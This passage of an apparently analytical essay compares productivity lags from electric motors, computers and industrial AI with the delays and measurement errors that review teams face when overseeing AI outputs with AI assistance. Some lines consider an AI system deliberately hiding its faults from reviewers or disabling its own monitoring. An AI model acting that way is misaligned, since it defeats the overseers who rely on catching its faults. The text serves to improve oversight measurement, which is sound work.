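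A hypothetical example shows how slow reorganisation could produce this pattern. A firm increases its computer capital by 50 percent in the first year and then holds it steady. Its productivity rises by 0.5 percent that year and by another 0.4 percent in each of the next five years as managers reorganise the work. Comparing changes one year at a time links the increase in computer capital to only the first 0.5 percent gain, because computer capital isn't growing when the later gains occur. Comparing changes over all six years links it to a gain of 2.5 percent, five times as much.

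The 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* describes a real firm of this kind, a wholesaler studied by Erwin Diewert and Ann Marie Smith. After installing a computerised inventory system, the wholesaler changed how it handled stock, and its productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. It held much less of each product but stocked many more products, so its total inventory hardly changed. Someone looking only at the total would have concluded that the system had achieved nothing.

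Several other things could make the measured contribution of computers grow with time:

- Errors in the data. A mistake in one year's computer figures is large compared with a one-year change and small compared with a seven-year change. Random errors therefore push the one-year estimate towards zero. Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that this explains part of the difference but calculate that the difference is too large for it to explain everything.
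- Reverse causation. Firms that are doing well may buy more computers. One study that they cite found that plants with advanced technology had often been more productive before they adopted it. Statistical corrections for this problem usually raised the estimated effect of computers instead of lowering it, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt admit that they had no very good way to make the correction.
- Practice. People may get better at using computers simply by using them, without their employer investing in anything else.

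The last of these is the hardest to exclude. It matters for oversight because an employer can speed up reorganisation by spending more on it, but can do less to speed up experience.

Whichever explanation is right, these results change the estimate of the delay. Computers roughly paid for themselves within a year, but most of their benefit took five years or more to arrive. The delay may have been longer, because the data covered eight years and so could not show changes over more than seven.

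The result also fits the high and steady returns in the earlier survey, which compared firms that had many computers with firms that had few. The firms with many had often had time to reorganise around them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that about half of the measured benefit disappeared once they controlled for stable differences between firms, such as how each organised its work.

### How much firms invested besides computers

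Intangible capital consists of lasting non-physical assets, such as procedures, skills and software, which company accounts often omit. Economists have estimated its size from share prices, because when investors value a firm at far more than the assets in its accounts, the difference may reflect the omitted assets. Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang found that a dollar of ordinary capital added about a dollar to the market value of a large American firm between 1987 and 1994, while a dollar of IT capital was associated with between $5 and $20. On this reading, the typical firm had between $4 and $19 of intangible capital for every dollar of IT.

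A later estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang put the market value at about $12 per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $4 to $20, which is no narrower than the first range. The data in the earlier study end before the technology boom of the late 1990s, so a bubble does not explain the result. But a firm with a strong brand or weak competitors would also have a high market value and could afford a lot of computers, so we can't tell from share prices how much of the $12 such firms had spent on reorganising.

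Project budgets are a useful check because they do not depend on investors. Enterprise resource planning systems are large software packages that handle a firm's purchasing, accounts and other routine business. In a survey that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, a typical project cost $20.5 million to start. Hardware made up less than 4 percent of this, and software licences and development another 16 percent. The remaining 80 percent or so went on items such as consultants, new business processes and training. These figures exclude the time of the firm's existing employees. Firms therefore sometimes spent twenty times as much on reorganisation as on machines, though the ratio for computers in general was probably lower because these projects are unusually disruptive.

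The ratio is a poor guide for AI assistance. A review team may pay very little for an AI assistant, and if the price halves, the ratio doubles without anyone doing more work. The number of months people must spend on preparation is more likely to carry over from computers to AI.

### The productivity J-curve

When firms build a lot of intangible capital, statistics understate their productivity growth at first and overstate it later. Suppose a company where 100 people produce goods worth $10 million a year moves ten of them to designing new procedures, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because the statistics still count the ten people as labor but don't count the procedures as output. A few years later, the procedures raise sales to $12 million. Measured productivity then jumps, although part of the gain is a return on the unrecorded investment.

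Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, put this into the growth accounting framework. Call measured TFP growth g_A. A correct calculation would differ from the standard one in two ways. It would add new intangible capital to output, because people produced it, and it would add the existing stock of intangible capital to inputs, because people use it. True TFP growth is then

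(1 − η) × (g_A − s × g_U) + η × g_I

Here η is the share of true output that consists of new intangible capital, and g_I is the growth rate of that investment. The stock of intangible capital grows at the rate g_U, and s is what it earns as a share of measured output. Subtracting this expression from g_A gives the error in the official figure:

error = η × (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) × s × g_U

Suppose measured TFP growth is 1 percent a year. Early on, intangible investment is 2 percent of output and growing by 30 percent a year, while the stock is small, with s at 0.5 percent and g_U at 20 percent. The error is 0.02 × (1 − 30) + 0.98 × 0.005 × 20, or about −0.5 percentage points, so measured growth is too low. Years later, investment is 3 percent of output but growing by only 2 percent a year, and the stock has become important, with s at 5 percent and g_U at 8 percent. The error is now 0.03 ×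 (1 − 2) + 0.97 × 0.05 × 8, or about +0.4 points, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data and estimated that by the end of 2017 the true level of TFP was 15.9 percent higher than the official one. Most of the adjustment came from software. The adjustment for research and development was small, at −1.6 percent, because firms have invested steadily in research for decades, so the uncounted output and the uncounted input nearly cancel out.

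The 15.9 percent depends heavily on the assumed amount of intangible capital that accompanies each dollar of computers and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the data to estimate this amount, so they relied on the earlier estimate of about $12 and assumed a total value of $10 for each recorded dollar, of which $9 is intangible. Lower values produce smaller adjustments. They also held the ratio constant, although a dollar spent on a company's first computer system in 1975 may well have required more reorganisation than a dollar spent on an upgrade in 2015.

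The adjustment also does not explain the slowdown after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. With intangible capital included, it fell from 2.20 percent to 0.71 percent, a larger drop of 1.49 points, because the adjustment raises growth more in the first period than in the second.

The timing of the error is a bigger problem for premise 2. On these estimates, intangible capital linked to computers had little effect on measured TFP until the 1990s. For software, the understatement was largest at the end of that decade, at up to about 1.25 points a year, when measured productivity was growing unusually fast. Uncounted investment therefore does little to explain why productivity looked so weak in the 1970s and 1980s, unless computers needed far more of it then than the constant ratio implies. Yang's preliminary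 estimates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, support the explanation better. They imply that official figures had understated growth by an average of over 1 point a year since the early 1980s. But that understatement also grew over time, so it would have been smaller when Solow was writing.

The upward half of the curve is also mostly a prediction. For software, the estimated gap between true and official TFP was still widening in 2017, more than twenty years after it opened.

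So complementary investment explains why individual firms had to wait better than it explains the national statistics, and the firms are the closer precedent for a review team. In the J-curve model, the early fall in productivity is an accounting error, because people are producing something valuable that nobody counts. For a review team, the fall would have real consequences, because half-built procedures, even if they are a valuable asset, will not catch the faults that occur in the meantime.

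### A test with AI in factories

The most direct evidence on whether AI follows a J-curve comes from American manufacturing. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8 percent used AI in 2021. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI consisted of systems such as machine vision for quality control and software that predicts when equipment will fail.

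A companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), scored plants on how widely they used AI and compared their productivity. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.3 percent lower TFP, after controlling for size, industry, management, equipment and other technology. With only a few of these controls, plants that used more AI looked more productive. The paper also used separate data on about 55,000 firms to track changes in each firm's productivity between 2012, when the paper assumes hardly any firms used AI, and 2017. In these data, a one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2 percent.

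McElheran and colleagues also produced a much larger estimate. To isolate differences in AI use unrelated to how well plants were managed, they used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held back adoption. Plants without this problem used more AI, and comparing them with the others implied that one standard deviation more AI lowered TFP by about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on having the expertise, roughly 3 percent of the sample, and many of those had digitised little of their information. Even so, it is hard to believe, because it would mean that adopting AI wiped out a typical plant's profits. Managers' views of their plants' AI expertise may also reflect other things about the plants, although the researchers found no sign of this in several checks. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent seem a better guide to the usual size of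 the dip.

The recovery is less well documented. Firms that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and labour productivity over the next four years than firms that did not. But this comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, and some of the firms that AI hurt most may have closed. The data do not include when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted or whether the later gains made up for it.

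This dip was mostly real, unlike the one in the national statistics. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, and their profits fell. McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement".

McElheran and colleagues found that plants at least 25 years old suffered most and dropped management practices that had worked well for them. Ordinary workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that losing such practices accounts for about half of the productivity loss at older plants, but the exact share means little because the calculation starts from the same kind of very large estimate. This is their most relevant finding for oversight because the lost practices were ways for people to notice that something was going wrong.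 Something similar may have happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human reviewers commented on far fewer changes after automated review spread.

The complements may also differ from one technology to the next. Bloom and his co-authors credited American firms' success with IT to their practice of rewarding and promoting good performers and dismissing bad ones. In the factory data, plants that managed people this way used less AI than others, while plants that monitored production closely used more. This finding is about how much AI the plants used, not how much they gained from it. Still, an organisation that was good at adopting computers shouldn't assume that the same habits will work well with AI.

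### What overseers would need to build

None of these studies covers people who check the work of AI systems, so any list of complements for oversight has to be based on analogy. Five complements seem likely.

- Labelled test cases, which are AI outputs that experts have already judged sound or faulty. Without them, nobody can tell how often the assistant misses a fault or raises a false alarm.
- Rules for choosing which cases a person sees. These save a lot of time if the assistant is reliable on the cases it clears, and let faults through if it is not.
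- Redesigned review steps. A reviewer who reads the assistant's verdict first may look less carefully than one who forms a view and then compares. Breast-screening programmes have faced the same question about when to show the computer's reading.
- Training in when to believe the assistant, ideally with practice on cases where the right answer is known.
- Authority to stop a system. Catching more faults is worth little if the reviewer can only write a report about them.

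These investments make each other more valuable, as well as the assistant. The test cases show which outputs the assistant can safely clear, and also supply material for training. Authority to stop a system is more useful when reviewers raise few false alarms, because managers will soon take it away from people who keep halting good work. MacroMed's new rules were similarly complementary, making operators responsible for quality and telling them to stop a line that was not running properly.

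Some organisations already have some of the things on this list. A software team can usually reject a change and has automated tests to run on it. A government office that checks AI-written benefit decisions may have neither, and would have to negotiate with lawyers and trade unions before changing who sees which case, so it would probably take longer to make these investments.

Test cases are probably the slowest item for a team that starts with none. Suppose a team wants to let its assistant clear routine cases, provided it misses fewer than 1 percent of faulty ones. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of catching 300 faulty cases in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So to be reasonably confident, the team needs the assistant to catch every fault in a set of about 300 confirmed ones. Two people who each find and confirm 12 to 13 faults a week would need twelve weeks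 to build that set.

In a hypothetical team of ten that includes those two people, each reviewer handles 40 cases a week. At first the assistant makes reviewers only 5 percent faster, because they must check all its output. After twelve weeks the team has its test cases and starts using them to train reviewers and try out rules for routine cases. After twenty-six weeks the new process is complete. One of the two builders goes back to reviewing, and the other keeps the test cases up to date. The catch rate stays the same throughout this example.

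| Period | People reviewing | Cases per reviewer per week | Cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Weeks 1–12 | 8 | 42 | 336 |
| Weeks 13–26 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| From week 27 | 9 | 60 | 540 |

If the team had switched on the assistant and kept everyone reviewing, it would have handled 420 cases a week. By the end of week 26, the actual team is 1,288 cases behind the total it would have reached that way. It then gains 120 cases a week on that total and catches up during week 37. For the first three months, a manager who watches only the weekly total sees a team with a new AI tool reviewing 16 percent fewer cases. Many managers would put the two builders back on reviewing, and the team would stay at 420 cases a week.

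Later, the manager would make the opposite mistake. From week 27 each reviewer handles 60 cases instead of 40. Some of that gain is a return on the test cases, but they aren't in anyone's budget, so the manager would naturally credit all of it to the assistant or the reviewers' skill. If the manager then saves money by cutting the job of the person who maintains the test cases, the damage won't be visible for a while.

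The dip in this example lasts months, compared with five to seven years in the data on computers. A small team has less to reorganise than a large corporation, and an AI system might build some of the test cases itself. But the example assumes that the test cases stay useful. If the developer replaces the AI system that the team oversees, the new version may make different mistakes that the old test cases don't reveal. If that happened every twenty-six weeks and the team had to start again each time, it would average about 370 cases a week, fewer than if it had never built any test cases. If the test cases lasted two years, the team would review about 18 percent more cases over that time than a team that had only switched the assistant on.

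## Measurement error in productivity and in oversight

One source of error in productivity figures is uncounted spending on procedures and training, which produces the J-curve. Another is that statisticians struggle to measure what firms produce. Managers have a similar problem when they try to find out whether an AI assistant has improved a review team.

### How better products can look like inflation

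Nobody can add shirts to haircuts, so statisticians start from sales and remove the effect of rising prices, which they call deflating:

real output = sales ÷ price index

Suppose a clothing manufacturer's sales rise from $1 million to $1.1 million, its prices rise by 10 percent, and its employees work the same hours. If the quality of the clothes is unchanged, so are real output and labour productivity. But if half of the price rise paid for better cloth, inflation was only 5 percent, and output and productivity both rose by 4.8 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.05). Statisticians try to adjust for quality, but they often lack the information to do it well.

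Variety is even harder to measure. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a clothing manufacturer that starts making shirts in more colours and sizes. Customers may value the choice, but each shirt costs more to make in short runs, so the firm looks less productive than one that makes one kind of shirt in one size. If it raises its prices, the statistics will probably show the increase as inflation. Computers may have led many firms to offer more variety by making it easier to keep track of a large range of products.

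Measured output can even fall when a service becomes more convenient. When a bank installs cash machines, its customers write fewer cheques, so a measure of output that counts cheques goes down. For some services, statisticians assumed that output was a fixed multiple of labour, which rules out any growth in measured labour productivity. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon corrected several such practices in the figures for finance, insurance and real estate, all heavy users of computers. Their corrections added 2.3 percent a year to productivity growth between 1973 and 1987, which made the measured level of productivity about 37 percent higher by 1987.

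Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems explained most of the gap between what people expected of computers and what the data showed. Sceptics replied that service had become worse in many ways, and doubted that six dozen brands of breakfast cereal were worth much to anyone. Brynjolfsson also acknowledged that measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If statisticians understate growth by one point a year both before and after firms buy computers, the error cancels out of the comparison.

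Most attempts to attribute the slowdown after 2004 to mismeasurement fail to meet that requirement. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) calculated that slower growth had cost the United States around $3 trillion of annual output by 2015, about a sixth of the economy. Existing estimates of what consumers gained from the internet and related technologies fell far short of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more information technology. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found that correcting the prices of computer hardware made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. Mismeasurement had been significant before 2004 too, and its effect was greater then because America made more of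 its own hardware.

These results don't settle what happened in the 1970s and 1980s. Baily and Gordon's correction is large enough that computers may well have helped banks and insurers more than the official figures showed.

### Perceived gains and measured gains

Surveying the people who use a technology might reveal benefits that statisticians miss. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives reported that AI had raised their firms' output per worker by 1.8 percent that year. They also estimated AI's effect on revenue and headcount, and subtracting the headcount change from the revenue change gives a gain of only 0.6 percent. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0 percent, while their forecasts for revenue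 and headcount implied 1.8 percent.

Baslandze and colleagues think the executives were noticing real improvements that had not yet reached revenue. In all four sectors they studied, the gain that executives reported for 2025 was about as large as the gain implied for 2026, which is consistent with sales taking a year to catch up. However, the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match shows only that executives expected sales to catch up. Prices could also explain some of the gap, since a firm that passes its savings on to customers may produce more without earning more. Or the executives may have been too optimistic about output per worker, which is harder to observe than revenue. We can't tell which explanation is right from their answers, because both figures come from the same executives' opinions.

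METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, found a clearer case of false optimism in a randomised trial in early 2025. The trial's abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

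Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they typically spent 119 minutes and thought they had spent about 80.

The slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent) and by an estimated 4 percent for the 47 new recruits (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero.

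METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment had lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the overall speed-up at 6 percent, with estimates from 5 to 25 percent for different developers and tasks. The higher estimates use assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

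One way around this problem is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it shows only how much the newer model helped compared with the older one.

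Evidence from whole organisations also points to sizeable gains. METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

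Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa still calculates that researchers' output has more than doubled, provided that each line of code is as good as before and the code is no more verbose. As with price indexes, the measure needs adjusting for quality, but here failing to adjust could make the gain look too large.

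AI now probably makes many developers faster, but it is unclear whether they still overestimate the speedup. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI to build things that were not worth building before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents put the increase at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

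The same could happen to reviewers. An assistant might help someone check three times as many things, most of them trivial, so a reviewer's own impression of the benefit is weak evidence. METR's difficulty in recruiting suggests that an employer should measure unaided performance early, because there will be no comparison group once reviewers refuse to work without the assistant.

### What "better" means for a reviewer

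Four measures cover most of what an employer would want to know about a review team. The catch rate and the false alarm rate describe its accuracy, and cases per hour describes its speed. Cost per fault caught is the team's total spending, including the cost of time wasted on false alarms, divided by the number of faults it catches.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. Without help, reviewers catch 60 percent of the faults and wrongly flag 5 percent of the 980 sound outputs. With an AI assistant, they catch 70 percent and wrongly flag 10 percent. They also review 12.5 outputs an hour instead of 10. An hour of review costs $60, and each false alarm wastes $100 of an engineer's time.

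| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 12 | 14 |
| Faults missed | 8 | 6 |
| False alarms | 49 | 98 |
| Hours of review | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of review and false alarms | $10,900 | $14,600 |
| Cost per fault caught | $908 | $1,043 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $1,000 | $18,900 | $20,600 |
| Total cost if each miss costs $10,000 | $90,900 | $74,600 |

The assistant improves the catch rate and the speed but worsens the false alarm rate and the cost per fault caught. The team spends an extra $3,700 to catch two more faults, so the assistant is worth using if a missed fault costs more than $1,850. A misaligned button on a web page probably costs less than that, and a leak of medical records costs far more. Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of missing a fault that lets an AI system disable its own monitoring, but the case for accepting more false alarms there is strong.

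Even so, the assistant may not deserve the credit for the extra catches. Reviewers can always catch more faults by becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a model from psychology, separates a person's readiness to raise the alarm from their ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The unaided reviewers score 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90, and the aided reviewers score 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81. On this model, the assistant has made them slightly less discerning. If the unaided reviewers had simply become more suspicious, they could have caught 14 faults with about 83 false alarms instead of 98. The model makes assumptions that may not hold for code review, but an employer who sees only the rise from 12 to 14 could easily be paying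 for software that does no more than a stern memo would.

That rise could also be luck. A trial needs roughly 350 faulty outputs in each condition, with and without the assistant, to reliably distinguish a 60 percent catch rate from a 70 percent one. If 2 percent of outputs are faulty, each condition needs about 17,500 outputs, and someone has to know which are faulty.

### Faults that nobody finds

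A review team's performance is harder to measure than a bakery's output of loaves, because the team can count the faults it catches but not the ones it misses. It therefore cannot calculate its catch rate. False alarms are easier to count, because someone usually investigates each flag and finds out whether anything is wrong.

Suppose the team catches 12 faults in March and 18 in June. There may have been 20 faults in each month, in which case the catch rate rose from 60 to 90 percent. Or the number of faults may have risen from 20 to 30 while the catch rate stayed at 60 percent, in which case the number of missed faults rose from 8 to 12. The monthly reports would look the same in both cases, although the team improved in the first and let more bad work through in the second.

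Real data are just as ambiguous. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI for coding. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Either more careful reviewers or worse code from the agents could explain these results. Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to affect the quality of the code as well as the amount, but one cannot tell from counts of comments and revisions alone how many faults reviewers missed.

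A fall in the number of faults reviewers find could mean that the AI system has improved, that reviewers have stopped looking, or that the remaining faults are too subtle for them to notice. The last possibility is the most worrying for AI safety, because a system that deliberately hid its faults would produce the same figures as one that had none.

### Ways to estimate what reviewers miss

An employer can estimate the catch rate by slipping known faults into the normal flow of work and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the measured catch rate is 80 percent. If they also catch 16 natural faults in the same period, the employer can estimate that there were 20 natural faults and that 4 got through.

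This calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. If reviewers actually catch only 40 percent of natural faults, there were 40 of them, and 24 got through. People can plant only the faults they have thought of, and may make them too obvious. Reviewers may also become more alert if they know about the test, or if it makes faults much more common than usual. Someone also has to remove the planted faults that reviewers miss, before those faults do damage.

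A prepared test set avoids that last risk. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long answers in which experts marked the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. In the medical set, AI models made the errors without being asked to, while answering questions chosen to be hard for them. Experts wrote the flawed answers in the science set, and a model produced those in the mathematics set.

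Recchia and colleagues scored the ability to recognise that an answer is flawed separately from the ability to identify what is wrong with it, because a reviewer can reject a bad answer for a bad reason. Some AI models that were about equally good at recognising flawed science answers differed considerably in how well they explained the flaws. In one programming task, the arguments gave the right verdict on a piece of code but the wrong reasons for it. Human experts identified the problem in only 26 percent of these arguments, and the best AI model did so in 40 percent. An overseer who checked only the verdict would have accepted all of these arguments.

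*FindTheFlaws* also shows that a trustworthy test set takes a lot of work to build. Experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical items reliable enough to use. Even then, the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, because experts describe the same error differently or disagree about where it first occurs. Recchia and colleagues used an AI model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. They acknowledge that this could favour certain styles of explanation, and that the flaws in their dataset may differ from those a deceptive system would produce.

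Flaws are also far more common in these sets than in most workplaces. Half of the science and mathematics answers are flawed, and more than two thirds of the medical ones, so a reviewer's warnings look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. The aided reviewers in the table catch 70 percent of faults and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound outputs. About 88 percent of their flags would be correct if half of all outputs were faulty, but only about 12.5 percent would be if 2 percent were faulty.

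Test sets also become outdated quickly. On most of these datasets, the 2024 and 2025 models that Recchia and colleagues tested already matched or outperformed the experts. The Center for AI Safety had a related problem with an AI judge that decides whether a client would accept an AI system's work. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four older systems, whose work people accepted 3.3 percent of the time. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same judge "badly overshot" on two newer models.

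A second option is to have another reviewer check the same work independently. If the first reviewer finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the total number of faults is roughly

N = a × b ÷ c

Biologists use this formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 of those are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, which leaves an estimated 4 that both missed.

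The formula works only if the two reviewers miss different things. Suppose there are really 30 faults, but 10 are too subtle for either reviewer to find. The counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, so the first reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 60 percent when it was really 40 percent. If both reviewers used the same AI assistant, the problem would be worse, because both would tend to miss whatever it missed. A fair re-review needs someone who has not seen the first verdict and who works without the assistant or with a very different one.

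The third source of evidence is what happens later, such as failures, complaints and reversed decisions. These outcomes reveal real faults, so nobody has to invent any. But many faults never come to light, because, for example, a person whose benefit claim an AI system wrongly rejects may never appeal. Outcomes also reveal little about false alarms, because an organisation that never releases a change does not find out how it would have performed. The evidence may also arrive too late. If a fault typically surfaces after a year and the developer replaces its model every six months, the team will usually be learning about a system it no longer oversees.

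Using all three methods would be sensible, since planted faults give quick results, re-review can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, and later outcomes can expose faults that both reviewers missed. But for catastrophic faults, waiting for the outcome defeats the purpose of oversight. That leaves planted faults and re-review, the two methods that depend most on what people can imagine and notice.

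### Which way the error is likely to run

All three methods tend to overestimate the catch rate, because planted faults may be too easy, reviewers share blind spots and some failures never come to light. As with the productivity slowdown, an error of the same size before and after AI assistance is introduced would cancel out, so overestimating the catch rate does not by itself mean that an employer will overestimate the benefit of the assistance.

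Measurement error is likely to grow when reviewers start using an AI assistant. If an AI model writes the planted faults, a similar model may be unusually good at spotting them, so the test will overstate the performance of assisted reviewers more than that of unaided ones. If all reviewers use the same assistant, they will make more similar mistakes, and re-review will catch fewer of them. Managers who have just bought a tool will also hear from people who like using it, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such people can be. Surveys can be falsely reassuring even inside AI companies. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI use was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

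Some errors instead make AI assistance look less useful than it is. A team that caught 12 of what it believes were 15 faults will report a catch rate of 80 percent. If a better assistant then helps an auditor find five more faults in the same work, the figure falls to 60 percent, although the reviewers are no worse than before. Managers may also abandon a useful assistant because they can see its false alarms but not the disasters it prevented. These errors are most likely in organisations that look hard for their own mistakes, and probably only a minority do.

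Mismeasurement could hide benefits that computers had already brought, but in oversight it is, on balance, more likely to make early reports exaggerate the improvement than miss it. An organisation could believe for a year or more that its reviewers had improved when they had not, and during that time it would have little reason to make the investments that would improve them.

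## Adoption lags from the electric motor to generative AI

Slow adoption is the remaining cause of delay in premise 2. A technology can be slow to reach its first users, to reach most users, or to be used intensively. American factories got their first electric motors in about 1883, drew half of their mechanical power from motors by about 1920, and gained the most from them during the 1920s. AI assistance has already reached its first overseers, so the second and third delays matter most for oversight.

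### From one central engine to a motor on every machine

The economic historian Paul David argued from 1989 onwards that computers, like electricity, would raise productivity only after a long transition. He restated the argument and answered his critics in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Warren Devine had described the engineering of electrification in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

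Before electricity, a factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and when one broke, every machine in the room stopped.

At first, factory owners put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in the mid-1890s. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but it kept its shafts and belts and made cloth the same way as before.

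The next arrangement, group drive, spread in the 1890s. Each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so a manager could switch off an idle department or put related machines together. General Electric used 43 motors this way at its plant in Schenectady, New York. Factories that switched to group drive typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so a 25 percent saving lowered total costs by at most about 0.75 percent.

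Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, removed the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it except on the largest machines, because separate motors needed much more total capacity than one shared motor. But without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. These were the claims of enthusiasts at technical meetings, but even a fraction of that gain would have been worth far more than the saving on coal.

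Unit drive still took decades to become standard. Some engineers defended group drive as late as 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962. The figures below come from Devine, but I have rescaled his index of output per hour.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour in manufacturing (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
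| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | About half | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

David points out that some of this delay is a matter of algebra. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a unit of output by a fraction k, and factories use it for a share s of their output. The average cost is then 1 − k × s, compared with 1 under the old method, and productivity grows each year by about

k × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − k × s)

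If s follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at one half. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator keeps shrinking. If the method cuts costs by 30 percent, the peak comes at about 54 percent adoption, and growth at 5 percent adoption is only about a sixth of that peak.

This explains why electricity had done little for productivity by 1899, but it does not explain the 1910s. At 25 percent adoption, growth should already have been about two thirds of its peak, and electricity should have contributed roughly as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s. But output per hour rose by 12 percent in the 1910s and 72 percent in the 1920s. The First World War and other inventions complicate the comparison, but the way factories used their motors probably accounts for part of the difference. Group drive was still common through the war, and David compared industries and found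 that the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the move to unit drive. Many factories therefore had electricity for years before it raised their productivity much.

### Why electricity is a poor clock

David used this history to argue that economists had lost patience with computers too early. Computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories by 1900. Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, which fits David's argument.

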